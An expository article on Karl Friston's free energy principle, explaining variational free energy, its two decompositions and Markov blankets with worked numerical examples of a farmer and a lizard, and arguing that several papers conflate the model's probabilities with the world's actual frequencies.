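# The free energy principle as a theory of agents: variational free energy, the model and the world

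## What the free energy principle claims and the terms it uses

The free energy principle is a mathematical account of how things that last relate to their surroundings. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed it in the mid-2000s as a theory of the cerebral cortex. He has since extended it to anything that keeps its form while interacting with the world outside it. According to the principle, such a thing behaves as if it had a statistical model of its surroundings and kept its observations unsurprising under that model. A fish is the usual example. Buckley, Kim and colleagues note in *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) that successful fish are nearly always in water, and that a long time out of water breaks down the processes that keep them alive. A fish that survives therefore almost always has the sensations typical of a fish in water.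 In the principle's terms, whatever the fish does to maintain this lowers a single number, its variational free energy.

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, write that systems "look as if" they estimate the causes of what they sense, and deny that the free energy principle is a claim about what things really are. The principle starts from a stipulated definition of a thing and supplies equations for whatever fits the definition. They compare it to the principle of stationary action in physics. Kepler's ellipses describe how planets move, Newton's laws explain the motion, and the principle of stationary action, from which Newton's laws can be derived, gives a reason for the form of those laws. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) draws the same comparison, calls the free energy principle "(almost) tautological", and accepts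 that no experiment could refute it as a piece of mathematics. An experiment could at most show that some class of real systems does not meet its postulates. We can therefore use the principle to learn about a bacterium only once somebody has shown that the bacterium fits the definition.

Maxwell Ramstead, one of the free energy principle's developers, wrote in his abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026) that adherents rank it with Darwin's theory of natural selection, while detractors see an overhyped and messy body of work that explains data after the fact. He added that people have presented it as an empirical principle, a mathematical theory of things, a metaphysics of mind and a theory of consciousness, and that it is hard to see how it could be all of these at once. Some of the confusion arises because different papers use the letter p for different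 probabilities.

### Models, surprisal and inference

The vocabulary is that of Bayesian statistics, and a farmer will do to introduce it. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, imagine one who wants to judge the soil of a field from the crop it yields. Suppose she assumes that 30% of fields have good soil, that good soil gives a heavy crop eight years in ten, and that poor soil gives one two years in ten. These assumptions form a *generative model*, a joint distribution over hidden causes and their observable effects:

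p_m(soil, crop) = p_m(crop | soil) × p_m(soil)

The last factor is the *prior*, the probability of each cause before any observation, and the factor before it is the *likelihood*. The subscript m marks these as the model's probabilities, which may be wrong about the district she farms in.

Now the field gives a heavy crop. Under the model, good soil with a heavy crop has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and poor soil with a heavy crop has probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The total probability of a heavy crop is therefore 0.38, which statisticians call the *evidence*. By *Bayes' rule*, the probability of good soil given the heavy crop is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. The revised distribution over causes, about 0.63 for good soil and 0.37 for poor soil, is the *posterior*.

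*Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under a stated distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the farmer's heavy crop has a surprisal of −ln 0.38, or about 0.97 nats, compared with 0.48 for a light one. Friston's papers mostly use the word "surprise", which has caused much confusion, as Buckley and colleagues complain, because the quantity does not measure the feeling of surprise. A bang with a probability of 0.9 under the model has low surprisal even if it startles the listener. *Entropy* is average surprisal and measures how spread out a distribution is. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33.

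The last basic term is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, using the first distribution to take the average. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It also depends on which distribution comes first. The divergence from the fair coin to the biased one is 0.51 nats, and the divergence from the biased coin to the fair one is 0.37 nats.

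### Variational free energy and its namesakes

With two kinds of soil, the evidence takes one addition. With many interacting causes the number of terms can grow exponentially, and for continuous quantities the corresponding integral may have no solution anyone can write down. Variational inference replaces the sum with a search. One picks a trial distribution q over the causes and adjusts it to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. Nobody can compute that distance directly without already having the posterior, but one can compute a quantity that differs from it only by a term q does not affect. Writing s for the observation and η for its hidden causes, that quantity is

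F = −ln p_m(s) + D_KL[q(η) ‖ p_m(η | s)]

*Variational free energy*, F, is the surprisal of the observation under the model plus the divergence of the belief from the model's posterior. Because the divergence cannot be negative, F is never below the surprisal. The negative of F is the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO), which machine-learning engineers maximise when they train certain generative models.

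Variational free energy is named for its resemblance to the free energy of thermodynamics, though it does not involve heat. Thermodynamic free energy, which Hermann von Helmholtz introduced in the nineteenth century, is E − TS, energy minus temperature times entropy. It gives the most work one can extract from a system at constant temperature and volume. Molecules that all fly in the same direction can drive a turbine, but if their motion is random, the same energy cannot all become work. Variational free energy has a similar form, an average "energy" (here a negative log-probability) minus an entropy. Helmholtz also held that perception uses an internal model to anticipate sensory input, but he never connected this idea to free energy. Gottwald and Braun credit the connection to Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel, who in 1995 built a neural network that learned by lowering variational free energy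 and named it the Helmholtz machine.

Buckley and colleagues prefer the name "informational free energy" and note that nobody can measure the quantity directly, because its value depends on reading brain variables as encodings of probability distributions. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025), a physics review, also warns that the term does not refer to a physical free energy. Friston had written in *Life as we know it* (2013) that minimising free energy lets biological systems "resist the second law of thermodynamics", before amending this to a related theorem about open systems. Ramstead and colleagues, including Friston, later called it untrue that living things resist the second law and said that organisms obey it exceptionally well. A fish's sensations have low entropy in the sense that the fish meets only a narrow range of them. Keeping to that range requires the fish to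 consume energy and raises the entropy of its surroundings.

A different free energy appears in models of decision, and Gottwald and Braun wrote largely to keep it apart from the variational one. It describes a decision-maker with limited time or computing power, such as an animal choosing a path away from a predator. A better path is worth something, and finding it takes deliberation, so the animal does best by maximising

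expected utility − (1/β) × D_KL[final choice distribution ‖ initial choice distribution]

The larger the number β, the less the effort of deliberation counts against a choice. When β is large the animal settles on the best path, and when β is near zero it does whatever it would have done without thinking. Variational free energy contains no separate utility and no penalty for effort. It measures the error between q and a reference model, and Gottwald and Braun note that one could design many other error measures with the same minimum. The two expressions coincide if one writes the reference model as an exponential of an energy, which helps explain why people treat them as the same. But an agent at the optimum of the decision quantity has balanced benefit against effort, whereas a q that minimises variational free energy is only the closest available approximation to the model's posterior.

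### From the cortex to every "thing"

The free energy principle began as a theory of the brain. In *A theory of cortical responses* (2005), Friston proposed that the cortical activity a stimulus evokes is the brain's attempt to lower the free energy the stimulus induces, and so to encode the stimulus's most likely cause. Learning is a change in the connections between neurons that lowers free energy averaged over all the stimuli the brain meets. The proposed mechanism was predictive coding, in which higher areas send predictions down, lower areas send back the errors, and activity shifts until the errors are small. The theory made predictions that anatomists could check. Sensory areas should form a hierarchy with connections running both ways, and the backward connections should be able to modulate responses as well as drive them. In this version, the generative model is physical, since its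 parameters correspond to the strengths of connections in the brain.

By 2010 Friston was using F to explain action as well as perception, and was presenting the result as a candidate for a unified theory of the brain. An animal can lower F by revising q, which is perception, or by changing what it senses, which is action. This is called *active inference*. If the animal's model predicts a certain body temperature and the animal senses a lower one, it can move somewhere warm until the sensed temperature matches the prediction. The mathematics therefore represents what the animal wants as something its model expects. Friston also argued more broadly that organisms must avoid dispersing into their surroundings, so they must keep surprisal low on average. Since they cannot compute surprisal, they lower a bound on it that they can compute.

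Until 2013, the argument was that a system which fails to minimise free energy cannot last. Friston found this somewhat tautological, and that year he reversed it to argue that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy. The new premises did not mention brains. They required only that the share of time a system spends in each of its states settles down in the long run, and that the system has a particular kind of statistical boundary, called a *Markov blanket*.

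The term comes from the study of probabilistic networks. A Markov blanket is a set of states that separates two other sets, in the sense that once we know the blanket, knowing one side tells us nothing more about the other. In the example from *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics*, the position of an object is an external state, the light pattern on the retina is a blanket state, and activity in the visual cortex is an internal state; given the retina, the cortex and the object are independent. With η for external states, μ for internal states and b for the blanket, the condition reads

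p\*(η, μ | b) = p\*(η | b) × p\*(μ | b)

where the asterisk marks actual frequencies, as opposed to anything a model assigns. Friston divides the blanket in two. Sensory states (s) are what the world does to the boundary, and active states (a) are what the boundary does to the world. External states influence the inside only through s, and internal states influence the outside only through a. For a cell, he takes the surface membrane as sensory and the protein filaments beneath it as active. A candle flame, in his view, has no Markov blanket at all, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once.

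The equation is a condition on correlation, whereas the division into sensory and active states is a condition on influence. A system can have the right pattern of influences and still violate the equation, because the inside may retain traces of the boundary's earlier states, and those traces can carry information about the outside that the boundary's present state lacks.

Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) gives the claim its widest scope. It attempts, "in a tongue in cheek way", a theory of every "thing" that one can distinguish statistically from other things. In this theory, Markov blankets nest inside one another. From far away, a planet is a surface with hidden states beneath it. Closer in, those hidden states include a city and its commuters, each commuter has a brain with its own blanket, and each brain has cells. The monograph calls the resulting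 physics of things that seem to infer *Bayesian mechanics*. For the principle to apply, *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) requires a system to hold a nonequilibrium steady state (a stable long-run pattern that needs a constant supply of energy) for an appreciable time and to have a Markov blanket. Ramstead and colleagues then surveyed Bayesian mechanics and relaxed the steady-state requirement in one version, which deals with whole paths through time. They use "belief" to mean only a probability distribution, with no content that could be true or false in the everyday sense.

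The core claim of the free energy principle is that, under certain conditions, one can describe either of two coupled systems as inferring the state of the other. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* rightly calls this claim "exceptionally ambitious". The 2019 theory is broader than the 2005 one, but it lost a way to be tested. Recordings from the visual cortex could have counted against the 2005 theory, but they have no bearing on the 2019 theory because its premises don't include neurons.

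### Whose probabilities

The meaning of p also changed along the way, so we need three symbols to keep track of it. The *belief*, q, is a distribution over external states that the internal states encode. The *generative model*, p_m, is the joint distribution over causes and observations used to interpret observations. The *actual distribution*, p\*, is how often states really occur when the system and its world run together. For the farmer, q is her belief about this field, and p_m is her set of assumptions about soils and crops. Suppose half the fields in her district have good soil, and she is right about how each soil yields. Then a heavy crop has a probability of 0.5 under p\* and 0.38 under p_m. Its surprisal is 0.69 nats under p\* and 0.97 nats under p_m, so a statement that somebody keeps surprisal low is incomplete unless it specifies the distribution.

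Writers on the principle broadly agree about q but differ over p_m. Buckley and colleagues describe a model encoded in the organism's brain, like the farmer's assumptions in her head. In the work that follows the 2013 paper, the model is the system's own long-run statistics. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* treats the steady-state density, the distribution a noisy system settles into and then keeps, as the evidence of "an implicit model", which amounts to setting p_m equal to p\*. The farmer then needs no assumptions about soil, because the model is how often soils, crops and her own actions occur together. The remaining possibility is that p_m belongs to a scientist, such as an agronomist who finds that the farmer's behaviour fits the 30% assumption but has no opinion on what goes on in her head. Gottwald and Braun allow for this by distinguishing models that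 an agent uses from models that an observer applies, and accounts of what an agent is actually doing from "as if" accounts of its behaviour.

How we interpret the model determines what it means for the model to be wrong. If the model is a set of assumptions in a farmer's head, she can be mistaken about her district. If it is the district's actual frequencies, it can't be mistaken about them. If it is an agronomist's model of the farmer and it fits her conduct poorly, the error is the agronomist's, not hers.

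## Two ways to split variational free energy

Variational free energy depends on a belief q, a generative model p_m and an observation s. Its definition is

F = E_q[ln q(η) − ln p_m(η, s)]

where E_q stands for an average over the external states η, weighted by the belief. The formula given earlier, surprisal plus a divergence, is a rearrangement of this one. A second rearrangement is just as common, and some papers, such as the critique *Forced Friends*, take it as the definition. Each consists of a negative log-likelihood plus a KL divergence, so a reader who meets them in different papers can easily take them for the same expression. They always add up to the same F, but their terms differ, and what people say about perception usually rests on one split while what they say about action rests on the other.

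### The derivations

The first split writes the model's joint probability as posterior times evidence, p_m(η, s) = p_m(η | s) × p_m(s). The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

F = E_q[ln q(η) − ln p_m(η | s) − ln p_m(s)]

The last term does not contain η, so averaging over η leaves it unchanged and we can move it outside:

F = −ln p_m(s) + E_q[ln q(η) − ln p_m(η | s)]

The remaining average is the KL divergence of the belief from the posterior:

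F = −ln p_m(s) + D_KL[q(η) ‖ p_m(η | s)]

The second split writes the same joint probability as likelihood times prior, p_m(η, s) = p_m(s | η) × p_m(η):

F = E_q[ln q(η) − ln p_m(s | η) − ln p_m(η)]

Every term now contains η, so nothing comes out of the average. Grouping the first term with the last gives

F = E_q[−ln p_m(s | η)] + D_KL[q(η) ‖ p_m(η)]

The likelihood in the first split is the *marginal* likelihood, another name for the evidence, and it does not depend on q. The likelihood in the second split is the probability of the observation given a particular external state, averaged over external states with weights given by the belief q, so it does depend on q. The divergence in the first split measures how far the belief is from the posterior, while the divergence in the second measures how far it is from the prior.

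The divergence from the posterior is the *evidence bound*. In the second split, the divergence from the prior is *complexity* and the averaged negative log-likelihood is *inaccuracy*. Many papers reverse the sign of inaccuracy and write F as complexity minus accuracy. Papers don't use these labels consistently. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, calls inaccuracy "accuracy" while describing it as an average error, and the preprint *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) uses "accuracy" for the divergence from the posterior, which belongs to the first split. Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff (2022), in *Free energy*, use plainer names, calling complexity a penalty for overfitting and inaccuracy a penalty for failing to explain the data.

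Kenny also derives both splits from one rule. Kenny treats the belief as a joint distribution over external states and observations that puts all its probability on the observation actually made. F is then the divergence of that distribution from the model's joint distribution. The rule is that one can work out such a divergence one variable at a time, in either order. Taking the observation first gives surprisal plus evidence bound, and taking the external state first gives complexity plus inaccuracy.

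### One reading, worked through

Consider a lizard whose surroundings are either warm or cold and whose skin sensor gives either a high or a low reading. The model is

p_m(warm) = 0.9, p_m(high | warm) = 0.8, p_m(high | cold) = 0.2

and the reading is low. For this calculation it does not matter whether the model is in the lizard's brain or in a biologist's notebook.

Warm surroundings with a low reading have probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 under the model, and cold surroundings with a low reading have 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The evidence is therefore 0.26 and the surprisal is −ln 0.26 = 1.347 nats. The posterior probability of warm surroundings is 0.18/0.26, or 0.692. Warm surroundings remain more probable than cold even after a low reading because their prior probability is as high as 0.9.

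Now suppose the belief is undecided, with q(warm) = 0.5. Straight from the definition, the average of −ln p_m(η, s) is 2.120, the belief's entropy is 0.693, and F is the difference, 1.427 nats. The terms of the two splits are

evidence bound = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.692) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.308) = 0.080

inaccuracy = 0.5 × (−ln 0.2) + 0.5 × (−ln 0.8) = 0.916

complexity = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511

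so that F = 1.347 + 0.080 by the first split and 0.916 + 0.511 by the second. Other beliefs about the same reading give these values, in nats:

| q(warm) | Surprisal | Evidence bound | Inaccuracy | Complexity | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (certainly cold) | 1.347 | 1.179 | 0.223 | 2.303 | 2.526 |
| 0.5 | 1.347 | 0.080 | 0.916 | 0.511 | 1.427 |
| 0.692 (the posterior) | 1.347 | 0 | 1.183 | 0.164 | 1.347 |
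| 0.9 (the prior) | 1.347 | 0.124 | 1.471 | 0 | 1.471 |

F is lowest when the belief is the posterior, where F equals the surprisal. In the second split, this belief is a compromise between inaccuracy and complexity. Inaccuracy is lowest if the lizard is certain that it is cold, since a low reading is most likely in the cold, and complexity is lowest if the lizard ignores the reading and keeps its prior. Mann and colleagues find the same pattern in an example where someone hears a cat meow in another room. The prior probability that the cat is in the kitchen is 0.6, and the meow is most likely if the cat is there. F is lowest when the believed probability is 0.8, between the prior and certainty.

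Complexity therefore penalises changes in belief. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) compares it to a regulariser, the term statisticians add to keep a model from fitting one observation too closely, and *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) describes a low-complexity explanation as one that assumes little beyond the prior. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) points out that complexity approximates "Bayesian surprise", the divergence of the posterior from the prior. In the example, Bayesian surprise, which measures how far the reading should move the belief, is 0.164 nats, while surprisal, which measures how improbable the reading was, is 1.347 nats.

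Mixing terms from the two splits gives wrong answers. For the undecided belief, surprisal plus complexity is 1.858 nats, and minimising that sum would return the prior, as if the lizard had no sensor. Inaccuracy plus the evidence bound is 0.996 nats, which is below the surprisal and so is not an upper bound on it. Minimising this sum would count the reading twice and put the probability of warm at 0.36.

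### A bound that one can compute

An upper bound on surprisal is useful because surprisal can be very hard to compute. With only twenty yes-or-no causes, the sum for the evidence has 1,048,576 terms. *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise* gives the example of a taster who notices citrus. To find the exact probability of that aroma, the taster would have to consider every combination of grape, region, winemaking technique and chemistry.

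F also involves an average over external states, but it is easier to compute than the evidence, partly because we choose q and can choose a simple one. If q treats the twenty causes as independent, twenty numbers describe it completely. The logarithm also helps. In most models the joint probability is a product of factors that each involve only a few causes, so its logarithm is a sum of small terms that we can average separately. The evidence is a sum of products, which we can't split up this way. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* notes that some accounts trace the use of variational free energy to Richard Feynman's work on quantum electrodynamics.

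The first split shows that F is a bound, but it doesn't give a practical way to compute F. When the evidence cannot be computed, neither can the posterior, so neither term is available by itself. The terms of the second split, inaccuracy and complexity, require only the likelihood, the prior and q. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) therefore treats the first split as a teaching aid and uses the second to describe how a system might minimise F.

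Mann and colleagues doubt that this justifies moving from surprisal to F in a theory of organisms. Adding any non-negative function to surprisal gives an upper bound, so they want a further premise that explains why the bound should be F. They also see no clear reason to assume that organisms have continuous models, and without that assumption they find the claim that surprisal is intractable weak. Advocates also disagree about why it is intractable. Friston once pointed to occlusion, since no amount of processing recovers the hidden parts of an object, but an easier calculation would not supply the missing information either. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy wrote that a creature would have to average over infinitely many copies of itself to calculate surprisal.

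Most of the rival bounds contain the surprisal itself and are no easier to compute, which partly answers the first objection. F is computable, and it equals the surprisal when the belief is exact, so an engineer has good reason to use it when the surprisal is hard to compute. To conclude that a lizard's nervous system lowers F, we would also need to know that the lizard has the same problem. In the two-state model above it does not, because computing the surprisal takes one addition.

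### The direction of the divergence and the cost of a simple belief

The divergence in the first split has the belief q as its first argument, so it averages over q. The reverse divergence, D_KL[p_m(η | s) ‖ q(η)], would average over the posterior, which we are trying to avoid computing. Kenny gives this as the reason for preferring the direction used in F.

The direction of the divergence matters when q cannot match the posterior. Suppose a warning light comes on when exactly one of two fuses has blown, and either fuse is equally likely to be the blown one. The posterior then gives probability 0.5 to "only A" and 0.5 to "only B". If q must treat the fuses as independent, any uncertainty about either fuse gives some probability to both having blown or to neither having blown. These outcomes have zero posterior probability, so the divergence is infinite. The only beliefs with finite divergence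 are certainty that only A has blown and certainty that only B has, each with a divergence of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Minimizing the divergence therefore makes q certain of an outcome whose posterior probability is only 0.5. Minimizing the reverse divergence would instead give each fuse a 0.5 probability of having blown, which is correct for each fuse alone but gives half the total probability to combinations that cannot occur.

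Assuming this independence is called the *mean-field* approximation. The standard algorithm for it adjusts one factor of q at a time, holding the others fixed. Kenny shows that no adjustment increases the divergence, but the algorithm can settle in a minimum that is not the lowest, so the result depends on the starting point. Neuroscientists more often restrict q to a Gaussian, or bell curve. Buckley and colleagues examine the usual version, which also assumes that the curve is narrow, and conclude that a brain working this way would represent the most likely causes of its sensations but not the details of their distribution. If two very different causes are equally likely, a narrow bell curve can cover only one of them.

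Restricting q also loosens the bound, because F then exceeds the surprisal by whatever divergence the restriction leaves. *Some Interesting Observations* argues that the size of this gap does not matter for a system whose states move downhill on F, as long as the gap is the same everywhere, because F and surprisal then have the same slopes. The paper accepts that nothing guarantees a constant gap. If the lizard's belief is stuck at 0.5, for example, the gap is 0.080 nats for a low reading and 1.126 nats for a high one.

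### Perception, action and learning

Of the three things F depends on, perception changes q, action changes s and learning changes p_m.

Perception revises the belief but leaves the observation and the model unchanged, so it cannot change the surprisal. It can only shrink the evidence bound. For the lizard with a low reading, it can lower F from 1.427 to 1.347 nats and no further. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* overstates the effect of adjusting the belief when it says that doing so approximates the posterior while also "ensuring that surprise remains low". The adjustment gives the lizard a better estimate of its surprisal but doesn't reduce the surprisal itself.

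To reduce surprisal under a fixed model, the lizard needs a different reading. Suppose its belief is at 0.692 and it moves onto a sunlit rock, where the next reading is high. Under the model, a high reading has probability 0.74 and surprisal 0.301. F falls from 1.347 to 0.814 before the belief changes. In the second split, complexity does not contain s and stays at 0.164, so the whole improvement is in inaccuracy, which drops from 1.183 to 0.650. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, use this split for the same purpose and describe action as sampling the input that the belief predicts. *Extended active inference* also notes that action can affect free energy only by changing sensory input.

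The same move is more complicated under the first split. Surprisal falls by 1.046 nats, but the gap between F and surprisal rises from zero to 0.513, because a high reading has a different posterior and the belief has not yet been updated. Perception can then close the gap by raising q(warm) to 0.973, which lowers F to 0.301.

Action guided by F therefore depends on perception. If the lizard's belief stays at 0.5, F is 1.427 nats whether the reading is high or low, because going from a low reading to a high one lowers surprisal by exactly as much as it raises the evidence bound. A lizard acting to lower F would then have no reason to seek the sun, even though a high reading is much less surprising under its model. *Perception and self-organized instability* makes the general point that if action minimises free energy instead of surprise, the internal states must minimise free energy too,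 to keep the bound tight.

F depends on the sensor reading, not the temperature itself, so a lizard that warmed only its sensor would lower F just as well as one that found a warm place. The model also need not be correct. Friston and colleagues stress that the equations that generate an agent's sensations can differ from those in its model, and that the agent's actions serve to hide the difference. In one of their simulations, the model predicted motion along a Lorenz attractor, a looping chaotic path, in an environment that would have brought a passive agent to rest. The agent treated its failure to move as a prediction error and corrected it by driving itself along the path. F applies to readings the agent already has. To compare actions whose results are still unknown, active inference uses a different score, expected free energy.

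Learning changes the model, so it can change every term in either split. If experience lowers the prior probability of warm from 0.9 to 0.5, the probability of a low reading becomes 0.5 and its surprisal drops to 0.693 nats. The lizard could also learn how its sensor behaves, which would change the likelihood. Fitting the model to a single reading would be a mistake, because a model that made low readings certain would reduce this one's surprisal to zero but make the next high reading infinitely surprising. In Friston and colleagues' account, learning therefore minimises free energy accumulated over time.

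Treating the model's unknown parameters as further hidden causes, about which the agent has beliefs, also blurs the line between learning and perception. The joint model over states and parameters then stays fixed, and learning means slowly revising q. In *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, the agent's internal states set the parameters of both q and the generative model. This assumes that the agent contains its model, which the definition of F does not require.

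### What both divergences leave out

The evidence bound compares q with the model's posterior, and complexity compares q with the model's prior. The likelihoods in both splits also come from the model, so the actual distribution p\* appears in neither split.

The usual notation makes this easy to miss. Buckley and colleagues say that the probability of a sensation should strictly be written p(s | m), to mark it as agent m's prediction, but they then drop the m because keeping it is unwieldy. Mann and colleagues assume for simplicity that the listener's model of the cat matches the cat's real habits, so p_m and p\* are equal in their example. Some papers are more explicit. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* uses R for the process that generates observations and P for the agent's model of it, and *Free-Energy Model of Emotion Potential* states that its p(x) is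 the brain's belief distribution and not the true one. But papers commonly call p_m(η | s) the "true posterior", where "true" means only that it is the exact result of applying Bayes' rule to the model.

Suppose the lizard lives somewhere that is warm only 10% of the time, and its sensor is as reliable as the model assumes. Then fewer than 3% of low readings come from warm surroundings. But after a low reading, a belief of 0.692 in warmth still has zero divergence from the model's posterior, so further perception under that model won't correct it.

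## What changes when observations come from the actual world

F applies to one reading at a time. A lizard gets thousands of readings over its life, and how often it gets each one depends on the climate, the sensor and where the lizard goes. To see how well a low F reflects the fit between model and world, we have to average F over readings drawn from the actual distribution, p\*.

### Averaging free energy over real readings

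Perception can produce a different belief for each reading, so write q(η | s) for the belief that follows reading s. Averaging the first split over p\* gives

E_p\*[F] = E_p\*[−ln p_m(s)] + E_p\*[D_KL[q(η | s) ‖ p_m(η | s)]]

The first term is a *cross-entropy*. It averages surprisals that come from the model, using weights that come from the world. Adding and subtracting ln p\*(s) inside the average separates it into two parts:

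E_p\*[−ln p_m(s)] = E_p\*[−ln p\*(s)] + E_p\*[ln p\*(s) − ln p_m(s)]

The first part is the entropy of the actual readings, and the second is the KL divergence of the actual readings from the model's predictions. Therefore

E_p\*[F] = H[p\*(s)] + D_KL[p\*(s) ‖ p_m(s)] + E_p\*[D_KL[q(η | s) ‖ p_m(η | s)]]

The middle term compares the model with the world, which neither split of F did for a single reading. But it compares them only on readings, and the actual frequencies of warm and cold don't appear in any of the terms. Perception can shrink only the last term, while learning can change the last two. Action can change all three, because a lizard that moves gets different readings.

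Engineers use the same identity in a simpler case. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, derive it for neural networks that learn the hidden causes behind a set of data. The data do not change during training, so their entropy is constant, and lowering average F amounts to lowering the two divergences. *InfoVAE* (2017) omits the constant from its formula. An animal's readings are not fixed in this way. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, which Friston co-wrote, point out that the entropy has to stay in the formula once an agent can influence its inputs, unless those inputs are noiseless or equally noisy everywhere.

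The identity also requires using the same belief throughout the calculation. Lu (2026), in *A Key Flaw in the Minimum Free Energy Principle*, argues that Friston's papers break this rule. According to Lu, they take q as the belief after a particular reading when they interpret average F as average surprisal, but as one belief for all readings when they interpret it as inaccuracy. Lu's own formula for the second case uses the updated beliefs as weights but puts the overall average belief inside the logarithm. Once the beliefs are optimal, the result is lower than the cross-entropy by the mutual information between readings and beliefs, so it is no longer an upper bound on average surprisal. Lu reports that Friston confirmed in correspondence that he means this quantity. If we write q(η | s) in both places, however, both interpretations hold, because they are two ways of splitting the same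 number. Lu's objection therefore applies to the ambiguous notation and to any calculation that mixes the two beliefs, but not to the identity itself.

### One lizard in three places

Keep the lizard's model as before: a 0.9 probability of warm surroundings, and a high reading with probability 0.8 in the warm and 0.2 in the cold. Its sensor, however, is better than the model assumes:

p\*(high | warm) = 0.9, p\*(high | cold) = 0.1

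Let perception be exact, so that the last term of the identity is zero and average F equals average surprisal. Under the model a high reading has a surprisal of 0.301 nats and a low one 1.347. In a place that is warm half the time, half the readings are high, so average surprisal is 0.5 × 0.301 + 0.5 × 1.347 = 0.824. The entropy of an even split is 0.693, and the remaining 0.131 is the divergence between the actual readings and the model's predictions. The same calculation for two warmer places gives these values, in nats:

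| Share of time warm | p\*(high) | Entropy of readings | Divergence from model | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.131 | 0.824 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.573 | 0 | 0.573 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.081 | 0.406 |

The model predicts the readings perfectly in the second place, but the lizard's average surprisal is lower in the third. This is because the entropy of the readings is 0.248 nats lower there, which more than offsets the 0.081 nats by which the fit is worse.

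If the lizard's belief were stuck at 0.5, F would be 1.427 nats for either reading, so average F would be the same in all three places.

### Perfect predictions and false beliefs

In a place that is warm 80% of the time, the lizard's model gives every reading its actual frequency but misjudges how likely warmth is after a low reading. The lizard then believes with probability 0.69 that its surroundings are warm, but they are warm after only 31% of low readings. The model overestimates how often the place is warm and underestimates how reliable the sensor is, and these errors cancel to give the right share of high readings, 74%. Under the model, the probability of a low reading in warm surroundings is 0.18 and that of a low reading in cold surroundings is 0.08, whereas the actual probabilities are 0.08 and 0.18.

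If successive readings are independent, the lizard cannot discover its mistake from its sensor, however many readings it collects. A second comparison in *InfoVAE*, between the belief averaged over all readings and the prior, would not help either, because the lizard's average belief in warmth is 0.9, which matches its prior. A second sensor could reveal the mistake. So could weather that lasts from one reading to the next, because the order of the readings would then carry information.

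Because of this error, a lizard that always acts on the more probable state under its model will treat its surroundings as warm after every reading, and it will be right 80% of the time. A lizard with the correct model would treat them as cold after a low reading and be right 90% of the time. Both have an average surprisal of 0.573 nats. Even the lowest F possible for the readings the lizard gets therefore does not guarantee true beliefs about the world.

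### When average surprise is an entropy

In *Life as we know it*, Friston wrote that under ergodic assumptions "the long-term average of surprise is entropy". *Ergodic* here means that the share of time a system spends in each state settles down, which lets us replace an average over time with an average over p\*. Ergodicity doesn't determine which distribution the surprisals are computed from. The average is an entropy if they are also computed from p\*, but if they are computed from p_m, it is a cross-entropy, which exceeds the entropy by the middle term of the identity.

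The statement is correct in Friston's 2013 paper because p there is the system's own ergodic density, so p_m equals p\* by definition. Friston writes this density as p(x | m), where m denotes the system, but in other papers m denotes an organism's model. *Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents* (2022), for instance, introduces m as an internal generative model of the world and then treats entropy as the expected surprise about sensory states "given the model". This average equals the entropy of the sensory states only if the model predicts their frequencies correctly. *Novelty or Surprise?* similarly states that the expected surprisal of observations from a random source is the entropy of that source, which is true only if the surprisal is calculated from the source's own probabilities. The paper adds that surprisal always presupposes a context or model.

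Buckley and colleagues use both meanings of surprisal in one argument. They first define it by the probability of sensory data in a "typical (habitable) environment", which is a fact about the world. They then argue that an organism cannot know this distribution and must instead lower free energy, which they compute from a model in the organism's brain. But F is an upper bound only on surprisal under that model. In the place that is always warm, a low reading has probability 0.1 under p\*, so its actual surprisal is 2.303 nats, while F for the same reading is 1.347.

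Clearer notation avoids the problem. *Active inference* (2019) draws separate diagrams for the process that generates outcomes and the agent's model of it. The diagrams share only the outcomes, and an asterisk marks the true states. *Brain activity and cognition* adds to the confusion by using "cross entropy" for the divergence of the belief from the model's posterior, and so writes free energy as surprise plus cross entropy.

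Part of Friston's argument still holds when the model is wrong. The two divergences in the identity cannot be negative, so average F is never below the entropy of the actual readings. An organism that keeps average F below some value therefore also keeps the entropy of its readings below that value. But average F can fall without the readings becoming less varied. If the lizard in the first location learns that high and low readings are equally common there, its average surprisal drops from 0.824 to 0.693 nats, while its readings stay as varied as before.

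### Matching the model or seeking its likeliest readings

Lowering average surprisal took the lizard past the point where model and world match. If it had lowered only the divergence, it would have stopped at 80% warm. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, study the general form of this difference. They compare two distributions that both belong to the agent, one over the observations it predicts from a course of action and one over the observations it wants. An agent with an "evidence objective" makes the predicted observations as probable as possible, on average, under the wanted distribution. An agent with a "divergence objective" makes the two distributions equal. The objectives differ by the entropy of the predicted observations, which the first agent lowers and the second keeps high.

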